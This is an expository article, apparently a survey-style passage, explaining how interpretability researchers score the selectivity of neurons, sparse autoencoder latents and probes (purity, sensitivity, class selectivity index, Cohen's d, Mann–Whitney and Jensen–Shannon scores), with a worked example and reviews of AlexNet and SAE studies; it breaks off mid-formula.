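# Measures of feature selectivity for sparse autoencoder latents and probes

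## What it means for a feature to be selective

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing long lists of numbers from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work involves finding a part of the network that responds to a concept, meaning something recognisable in the input such as a language, a famous bridge or a coding error, and then checking whether it responds to that concept alone. They call the part selective if it passes some test of responding to that concept and not to others. Different groups use different tests, so the word has several meanings. The difference matters in practice. For example, a developer who hopes to catch harmful requests by watching one part of a network needs to know both how many of the alarms are real and how many harmful requests set off no alarm.

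### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps:

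$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding of the input, and $h'_k$ is the residual stream midway through layer $k$, after the attention module has added its output.

A neuron is one entry of the vector inside an MLP. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives concepts some tendency to align with individual entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis. To a first approximation, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could multiply it by a random invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that read from it, and have the same model in different coordinates.

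By this argument, a neuron is a reasonable place to look for a concept, but a single dimension of the residual stream is not. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, dispute the claim about residual dimensions. They read each dimension separately, keep only its sign, and detect concepts from sets of dimensions whose signs agree. Because concepts might be found in neurons, residual dimensions or more elaborate constructions, it helps to have one word for all of them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number for each input.

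### Why one neuron may respond to several concepts

Some neurons are monosemantic: they respond to a single concept. Early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, contain neurons that detect curves and apparently little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to *unrelated* things. Whether a neuron meets that definition is partly a matter of judgement, since one that responds to cats and dogs could be said to represent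 two concepts or the single concept of pets.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent each feature with its own direction, though with some interference: when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together.

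Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon shows how polysemanticity arises. If a regular pentagon is turned so that one feature lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. That single coordinate is therefore positive for three different features.

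That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemanticity has other possible causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example without superposition. Their network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, so a neuron's poor selectivity score is not in itself evidence of superposition.

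### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If concepts correspond to directions that do not line up with neurons, one has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a much longer vector of mostly zeros, and then reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ from it. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes

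$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

Each $f_i$ is a latent. Its column of decoder weights, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction whenever it is above zero. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

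where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. An SAE latent thus comes with a natural definition of firing, namely $f_i > 0$, that a residual dimension lacks.

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had between about 1 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Few of the latents duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of those that Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is a substantial share, but the remainder could still contain a concept that no latent represents. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between the number an SAE computes and the concept that the number is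 supposed to track.

A linear probe is a classifier $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ trained on labelled examples to predict from the activations $h$ whether a concept is present. Unlike an SAE, it needs labels, and the researcher chooses the concept in advance.

### Three meanings of selectivity

A unit is usually called selective for a concept if most of its firings fall on that concept. This matches what someone browsing a unit's examples wants to know, which is whether the concept is present when the unit is on. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, a concentration of more than 600 times. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation exceeded 5. They gave this kind of evidence more weight than any other in ruling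 out polysemanticity, which is reasonable because a unit that fires only in one rare context cannot also be firing for something unrelated.

In work on probes, selectivity means control-task selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones. It tests whether the probe succeeded because the activations carry the concept or because the probe is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. A probe can be selective in this sense even if it also responds to other concepts. For example, a probe for Arabic script could score well while reading a direction that is also active for Hebrew, as long as the test data contained little Hebrew.

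A feature can also be selective in a causal sense, if removing it harms one concept and leaves the others intact. This sense concerns what the model uses the feature for. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero in a short Arabic text, the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse and its prediction of a full stop improved. Later researchers turned this kind of check into numerical scores such as targeted probe perturbation, which compares the damage to probes for different concepts.

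A unit can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. An SAE learns from activations alone, so a latent could in principle fire only on one real pattern in the training text, yet removing it would not change the model's output. Barez and colleagues point out that probes have a similar weakness, because they can decode information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use. The causal test can miss a unit that the model does use, because the model may hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy then does little harm.

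### Purity, sensitivity and the two-by-two table

The firing sense of selectivity is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are about some concept. An SAE latent fires on 80 of these 100 tokens and on 120 of the other 9,900, always with an activation of exactly 5.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 80 (true positives, TP) | 120 (false positives, FP) | 200 |
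| Latent is silent | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 9,780 (true negatives, TN) | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Purity is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent fires:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{200} = 0.40 \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

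The false-positive rate is the share of tokens not about the concept on which the latent fires, $FP/(FP+TN) = 120/9{,}900$, or about 0.012. The base rate is the share of all tokens that are about the concept, here 0.01. The latent fires on four fifths of the tokens about the concept, but three in five of its firings are false positives.

The names for these quantities vary enough to cause mistakes. In machine learning, purity is called precision and sensitivity is called recall. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call purity "specificity", but in statistics that word means $TN/(TN+FP)$, which is one minus the false-positive rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes the statistical definition in its table of measures. Oikarinen and colleagues reverse the machine-learning terms. Most authors treat the unit's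 firing as a prediction of the concept, but they treat the concept as a prediction of when the unit will fire, so they call purity "recall" and sensitivity "precision". Their usage is consistent, but a reader has to swap the two measures when comparing their results with anyone else's.

High purity does not guarantee high sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model examples of text on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many made the latent fire. They applied this to an SAE with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The true share with poor sensitivity could well be higher, because they had already excluded most of the latents they sampled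 for firing too rarely or failing to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The Arabic latent also misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in places where a different latent fires instead.

Purity also depends on how common the concept is. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $r$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, and

$$\text{purity} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + r\,(1-b)}$$

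If the concept in the example were ten times as common and the latent still fired at the same rates on tokens with and without it, the latent's purity would rise from 0.40 to 0.88. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, report almost the same rise in a simulated classifier, from 0.39 with one positive in a hundred to 0.87 with one in ten. A purity figure therefore means little without its base rate, and one from a test set where half the examples contain the concept is almost useless for predicting how the unit will behave on ordinary text.

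All the measures so far require a decision about what counts as firing. For a unit with graded output, one can instead try every possible threshold and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the chance that a random concept token scores above a random other token, with ties counted as half:

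$$\text{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) says that people often ignore the second term because ties are usually rare. Ties are the norm for SAE latents, however. In the example, 9,800 of the 10,000 tokens share a score of 0, and the other 200 share a score of 5.

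Unlike purity, the ROC AUC does not change with the base rate, and statisticians disagree about whether this is an advantage. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can make a classifier look better than it is when positives are rare. Richardson and colleagues reply that rarity does not inflate the ROC AUC, since it describes the classifier independently of the dataset. These positions are mathematically compatible, and the choice of measure depends on its use. There is good reason to prefer the ROC AUC for comparing two latents across different collections of text, but purity is needed to judge whether a particular firing indicates that the feature is present.

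The latent in the example is therefore good or mediocre depending on the measure. Its later scores range from about 0.4 to 0.99, all correctly calculated from the same 10,000 tokens.

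## Comparing a unit's activations on one class with the rest

The simplest way to score a unit is to run labelled examples through the network, average the unit's activation over each class, and compare the highest average with the others. This requires no training and no decision about what counts as firing. Neuroscientists were scoring brain cells this way by the early 1980s, and machine-learning researchers later adopted the method for image classifiers, where every image comes with a class label. Researchers now use several measures derived from it to select SAE latents.

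### The class selectivity index

The version that later studies of networks took up comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. For each unit they computed the mean activation on every class of test images, and then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. A score of 0 means that the unit's average activity is the same for every class, and 1 means that the unit is active for one class only. This range assumes that activations never fall below zero, as is the case after a ReLU.

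Take again the latent that fires on 80 of 100 concept tokens and on 120 of 9,900 others, always with an activation of 5. Its mean is 80 × 5 / 100 = 4.00 on the concept and 120 × 5 / 9,900 = 0.06 elsewhere, so the index is

$$\frac{4.00-0.06}{4.00+0.06} = 0.97$$

This is close to the maximum, even though 60% of the latent's firings are on tokens outside the concept. The 120 false positives hardly raise an average taken over 9,900 tokens.

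For a latent with only one level of activation, the index simplifies to $(s-r)/(s+r)$, where $s$ is the sensitivity and $r$ the false-positive rate. This equals $2p-1$, where $p$ is the purity the latent would have if exactly half of all tokens contained the concept. The index therefore makes any unit whose concept is rare look purer than it is. In the example, $p$ is 0.985, but the real purity is 0.40.

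The index also favours sparse units because it depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $r$. A latent that fired on 8 of the concept tokens and 12 of the others would also score 0.97, despite missing 92% of the concept. A unit can even score highly without favouring any class. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on ten images from ten different classes, in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size. One of the ten classes supplies $\mu_{max}$, and the other nine are averaged with 990 classes at zero, so the index is 0.98. SAE training favours latents that rarely fire, so a high index is much weaker evidence of selectivity for an SAE latent than for a neuron that is active on most inputs.

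The index also changes when a constant is added to every activation. If every activation in the worked example were higher by 10, the two means would be 14.00 and 10.06 and the index would fall to 0.16, even though the latent would separate the concept from other tokens just as well. This makes the index unsuitable for residual-stream dimensions, which can be negative or positive and have no natural baseline.

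Morcos and colleagues recognised that their index does not measure information, noting that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. The networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information between a unit's activation and the class. Morcos and colleagues also found that highly selective units in their convolutional networks were no more important than other units when ablated.

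Recent variants keep the class means and change the formula. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides a filter's ten class means by their sum to get a distribution $p$, and scores the filter as $1 - H(p)/\log(10)$, where $H$ is entropy. *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Deshpande, 2026) scores units in a sparse layer (not an SAE) by the highest class mean minus the lowest, divided by the highest. These measures can give very different scores for the same unit. If a unit's means on four classes are 5, 5, 5 and 0, the original index is 0.20 and the entropy score, adjusted for four classes, is 0.21. Deshpande's index is 1, because a unit only has to be silent on one class to get the maximum score.

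### Labels of the most activating examples

An alternative is to ignore averages and look at the examples that activate a unit most. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, took up to 100 such images for each neuron in an image classifier and weighted each image's label by how strongly the image activated the neuron. They then counted the smallest number of classes, $M$, that together covered a fixed share of the activation. With $N$ images, their index is

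$$\gamma = \frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

The score is 1 if a single class suffices and 0 if every image is needed and each has a different label. It stays high even when several classes are needed. A neuron whose top 100 images require ten classes scores 0.91, whether the ten are breeds of dog or unrelated.

Top-activation precision is a simpler measure, the share of a unit's most activating examples that belong to one class. In Zhou and colleagues' 2015 version, people inspected the 60 images that activated a unit most, and the unit counted as an "object detector" if more than 75% of them showed the same kind of object. Top-activation precision is purity at a very high threshold, so it isn't affected by examples below that threshold, where most of the concept's examples may lie.

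### Two studies of AlexNet

In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) tested how these scores behave on real units in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They recorded the activations of several thousand units on the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. They computed the class selectivity index, which they call CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity), for each unit's second-best class as well as its best.

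They also proposed a strict alternative, top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class does. This is the sensitivity at a threshold high enough to make purity perfect. The averages for three hidden layers were as follows.

| Layer | CCMAS, best class | CCMAS, second-best class | Precision of top 100 images | Top-class selectivity |
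|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 9.6% | below 0.25% |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 12.1% | below 0.25% |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 15.4% | below 0.25% |

The second-best column is particularly strong evidence that a high CCMAS does not mean a unit responds to only one class, because the runner-up's score is almost as high. CCMAS compares each class with an average over the other 999, which no single class can raise by much, so several classes can be far above the average at once. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, with 14%.

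Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial data, with ten classes of 100 images each, to show that CCMAS can be misleadingly high or low. In the first case, one image activates the unit and all others leave it at zero. CCMAS is 1.0, the same as for a unit that responds to all 100 members of the class and nothing else, although top-class selectivity is only 1%. In the second case, the unit is highly active for all ten classes, but its activation is 0.1 higher for one class than for the others. A threshold would separate that class perfectly, yet CCMAS is 0.06 because it depends on where zero lies on the activation scale.

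In a follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) added standard measures from signal detection. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Precision can also overstate selectivity. One unit in fc6 had a CCMAS of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images were monarch butterflies, which makes it an object detector by the 75% rule. But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a sensitivity of 5%. If any activation above zero counts as firing, sensitivity rises to 94%, but the unit then fires on about 120,000 images, only about 1% of them monarchs. No threshold made any hidden unit a good detector of its class. The highest top-class selectivity they found in the hidden layers was 8%.

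A unit can also have a higher average activation on one class than on the rest when none of its top images belong to that class. The follow-up examined a unit in GoogLeNet, a later image classifier, that another method had labelled a bus detector. Its mean activation was 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other images, giving a CCMAS of 0.52, but none of the images that activated it most were of buses.

As a further check, the researchers generated synthetic images that strongly activated each unit and asked people whether they could see a common object in them. For about 3% of the fc6 units, more than 80% of the participants said yes. The object they named matched the class with the highest CCMAS in only 19% of these cases, compared with 95% in the output layer, where each unit is assigned a class in training.

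These results are clearer evidence against the scores than against the selectivity of the units. People chose ImageNet's class labels, and a hidden unit could respond very selectively to something they did not include, such as an orange-and-black pattern. It would then have poor sensitivity and purity for monarchs without being polysemantic. Gale and colleagues accept that the monarch unit responds to *some* feature that is more frequent in monarchs, and that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. But there is good support for their narrower conclusion that a precision of 0.98 or a CCMAS of 0.92 does not show that a unit detects the class.

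### Class purity of SAE latents

Researchers now regularly use class purity for SAEs trained on image models. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and allowed a fixed number $k$ to be active on any image. For each latent, they found the ImageNet class on which it fired most often. Binary purity is the share of the latent's firings that are on that class. Weighted purity is the same share with each firing weighted by its strength. In the worked example both are 0.40, because every firing has the same strength.

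With an SAE on the image model CLIP, average binary purity fell from 0.22 at $k = 32$ to 0.10 at $k = 128$, and average weighted purity fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The drop makes sense because a larger $k$ forces more latents to be active on each image, including some that fit it poorly. Weighted purity was higher than binary purity in every configuration tested, most strikingly for an SAE on a vision transformer at $k = 128$ (0.22 versus 0.07). Strong activations are thus more class-specific than weak ones, as Bricken and colleagues found for their Arabic latent.

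A purity of 0.22 is far above what random firing over 1,000 classes would produce, but it is hard to say whether it is good. ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds, so a perfect dog latent that fired equally on all of them would score about 0.01. A latent that fired on only one image would score 1, because that image's class would be its dominant class. The measure is better suited to comparing SAEs of the same size on the same data, which is how Jacquier and colleagues use it. One of their modified training methods raised binary purity on the vision transformer from 0.24 to 0.38 at $k = 32$.

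Purity among the top activations has the same weakness here as it had in AlexNet. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with older ways of decomposing the activations of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. It tests each method on photographs in which people had labelled every region. It reports purity among the 16 patches that scored highest on a feature, and mean average precision, which takes account of purity at every level of sensitivity. K-means clustering, which assigns each patch to one of 16,384 clusters, had a purity of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a standard SAE. But its mean average precision was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the SAE. This is probably because k-means splits a class into many small clusters, each of which is pure but contains only a small part of the class.

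### Cohen's d and the Mann–Whitney statistic

Cohen's d addresses one defect of the class selectivity index by dividing the difference between two means by the spread of the data:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_2}{s_{pooled}}, \qquad s_{pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$ are the mean activations in the two groups, $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ their sizes. Adding 10 to every activation does not change $d$. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as a large effect.

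The latent in the worked example has a $d$ of 6.8, which is so high mostly because the latent is sparse. It is inactive on 98% of the tokens, so the pooled standard deviation is only 0.58. The value of $d$ also depends on the proportion of concept tokens in the dataset. If the dataset had equal numbers of concept and other tokens, with the same firing rates, the pooled standard deviation would be 1.47 and $d$ would fall to 2.7. Values of $d$ from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable, even for the same latent.

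Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use Cohen's d to rank SAE latents by how differently they respond to text with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Ranking by ROC AUC or by the ratio of firing frequencies gave consistent results. But agreement between scores does not rule out a confound that affects them all. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the selected latents.

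Ma and colleagues score whole texts, representing each text by the latent's highest activation on any of its tokens. This common step can greatly change how selective a latent appears. The latent in the worked example fires on 1.2% of tokens outside the concept. If those firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 91% of 200-token texts that never mention the concept. A latent that looks selective on individual tokens may therefore look useless when whole texts are scored, especially long ones.

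The Mann–Whitney U statistic avoids averages altogether. It compares every example from one group with every example from the other, and counts the pairs in which the first has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. Beattie and colleagues turn it into a score for SAE latents that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation:

$$\text{selectivity} = \left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right| \times 2$$

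The worked example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs. In 80 × 9,780 = 782,400 of them, the latent fires on the concept token and is silent on the other. In 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs it fires on both, and in 20 × 9,780 = 195,600 it is silent on both, so there are 205,200 ties. Then $U$ = 782,400 + 102,600 = 885,000, and

$$\left|\frac{885{,}000}{990{,}000} - 0.5\right| \times 2 = 0.79$$

The fraction $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the ROC AUC, here 0.89. For a latent with one level of activation, the score also equals the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, 0.80 − 0.01. The class selectivity index divides that difference by the sum of the two rates. This division lets a latent that almost never fires score highly. Without it, a latent that fires on 5% of the concept's tokens and nowhere else scores 0.05.

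Like the ROC AUC, the Mann–Whitney score does not change with the base rate, so a latent can score 0.79 even if most of its firings are false positives. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the difference, so a latent that is silent on the concept and active everywhere else would score 1.

Beattie and colleagues chose the score for a problem in which direction doesn't matter. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are butterfly species that have evolved to look alike, and biologists tell their matching subspecies apart by small differences in wing pattern. The researchers trained SAEs on DINOv3's activations for 24,800 *Heliconius* images. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in each image and used these values to rank the latents by how well they separated the two subspecies in each of three mimic pairs. They supplied the subspecies labels but didn't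 specify which parts of the wing to compare.

A co-author with expertise in the butterflies then examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of the three pairs. In each pair, between three and five of these latents corresponded to known diagnostic traits. The top latent always did, and its trait was the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays or the position of the red patch on the forewing. One image that strongly activated the latent for ray shape appeared to be an exception, but its species label in the dataset was wrong.

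This is good evidence that the score can bring meaningful latents to the top of a list of thousands. It is weaker evidence for the Mann–Whitney score specifically, since the expert did not assess the latents ranked highest by Cohen's d or another index. There were also only three pairs, and the expert was part of the team. These objections are minor when selecting latents to look at, because a person checks each candidate anyway. The concern is larger when selecting latents to modify, because Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that class-mean differences, correlations and rank tests do not in general determine what intervening on a latent will do. They describe these scores as current practice for choosing SAE latents.

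### Comparing whole distributions

Two means can be equal while the activations behind them are distributed quite differently. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compare the full distribution of a unit's activations on each concept. With $k$ concepts, let $f_i$ be the distribution on concept $i$ and $M$ the average of all $k$ distributions. Their separability score is

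$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the distributions are identical, mixing them adds no entropy and $D$ is 0. If they do not overlap at all, the activation reveals exactly which concept is present, and $D$ is 1.

$D$ was higher on average for the latents of two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B than for the dimensions of a layer of the model itself. On a dataset of news articles in four categories, the average was 0.37 for the model's dimensions, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. The smallest gain was on text labelled by emotion, where the averages were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45.

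Some of this gain may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall on a single concept, so a latent that fires only once in the dataset scores 1. A wide SAE is likely to have more such latents than a narrow one. Distributions estimated from a few firings also tend to overlap less than the true distributions do, which further raises the scores of rare latents.

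The rule suggests that the distributions leave out inputs on which a unit does not fire. Excluding these inputs lowers $D$ from 0.75 to 0 in the worked example, because the latent's activation is 5 whenever it fires, whether or not the concept is present.

Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a unit active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations for each lie in separate ranges. By that standard, a unit with activations around 2 for cats and around 6 for cars would score 1, and one could tell from its value which of the two was present. But most people would call the unit polysemantic, and anyone who took its firing as a sign of cars would often be wrong. $D$ is better understood as a measure of how much a unit reveals about a set of concepts than of whether it responds to only one.

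### How far the scores disagree

Comparing the original latent with two invented ones shows how the scores can reverse a ranking. The rare latent fires on 5 of the 100 concept tokens and on no other tokens. The broad latent fires on all 100 concept tokens and on 990 of the 9,900 others. All three latents have an activation of 5 whenever they fire.

| Score | Original latent | Rare latent | Broad latent |
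|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's d | 6.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Mann–Whitney selectivity | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Jensen–Shannon separability, silent tokens included | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

Each of the three latents ranks first on at least one of the five scores. The rare latent is the better choice when false positives must be avoided, and the broad one is better when every instance of the concept must be found. The class selectivity index helps least with this choice because all three latents score above 0.8 on it.

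Selectivity measures disagree in a similar way on real units. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in an image network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first was a face selectivity index, with a unit classed as selective if its response to faces was about twice its response to other things. The second was d-prime, a standardised difference of means much like Cohen's d. The other two were a rank test based on the same comparison as the Mann–Whitney statistic, and t-tests comparing faces with each category of non-face images.

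The face selectivity index classified up to 20% of individual units as selective, while none of the other measures classified more than 3%. When Lado and Dobs scored whole filters instead, combining each filter's activations across the image, d-prime classified the most, up to 35%. Part of the discrepancy must come from the cutoffs, since a doubled response is not equivalent to a *p*-value below 0.001. But the measures also ranked filters differently, and rankings do not depend on cutoffs. In the last convolutional layer, d-prime, the rank test and the t-tests ordered the filters similarly to one another and differently from the face selectivity index. None of the four closely matched the order of importance from ablation. The face selectivity index came nearest, with a correlation of 0.29 in absolute value.

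The choice of measure made much less difference to how useful the selected filters were as a group. Lado and Dobs used each measure to select 96 filters and trained classifiers to identify 100 people from the filters' activations. Accuracy was almost the same for all four sets. Agreement among the measures also rose with depth in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. Both results come from one type of network and one category, faces, which is unusually well defined. Still, they suggest that the number of units counted as selective depends heavily on the measure, while units chosen for further study may be equally useful as a set whichever measure is used to choose them.

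## Counting signs and firings

Scores built on class means depend on how strongly a unit responds. A simpler approach counts only how often the unit is positive. It uses $p_+$, the share of concept examples on which the unit is positive, and $p_-$, the same share among all other examples. An SAE latent with a ReLU is positive exactly when it fires, so $p_+$ is its sensitivity and $p_-$ its false-positive rate. A dimension of the residual stream is almost never exactly zero, so its count divides all tokens into positive and negative ones.

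### The difference in firing rates

The most direct score is $p_+ - p_-$. For the latent in the worked example, this score equals the Mann–Whitney selectivity, 0.79, because all the latent's firings have the same strength.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this difference to look for latents that track whether a language model recognises a name. They prompted two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between. For each SAE latent, they then recorded how often it was active on the last token of known names ($f^{known}$) and of unknown names ($f^{unknown}$), and computed

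$$s^{known} = f^{known} - f^{unknown}, \qquad s^{unknown} = f^{unknown} - f^{known}$$

A latent could score highly on players because it responds to something about basketball, so they computed the score separately for the four types of entity and kept the lowest. A latent with 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs would get 0.1. They also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Without such a filter, a latent that was active on every known name, no unknown name and half of all ordinary words would get a perfect 1, because the score compares known names only with unknown ones.

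The best latent for unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B fired on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". Increasing its activation in the chat version of the model made the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities. Removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The latent selected by the count therefore affects the model's behaviour, although the count alone could not have shown this.

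### Detecting concepts from signs

Nalagatla and colleagues apply the same kind of count to dimensions of the residual stream. They first run each token in the model's vocabulary through the model with only the start-of-sequence marker before it, and store the sign of every dimension at a chosen layer. For Gemma 3-4B, there are about 262,000 tokens and 2,560 dimensions. Each sign takes one bit, so even for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the signs take only 93 megabytes per layer.

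The method does need some labels. For each concept, such as animals, the researchers choose a list of example tokens, called anchors, nominally 50 of them. They then compute $p_+$ over the anchors and $p_-$ over the rest of the vocabulary, and score each dimension $d$ by

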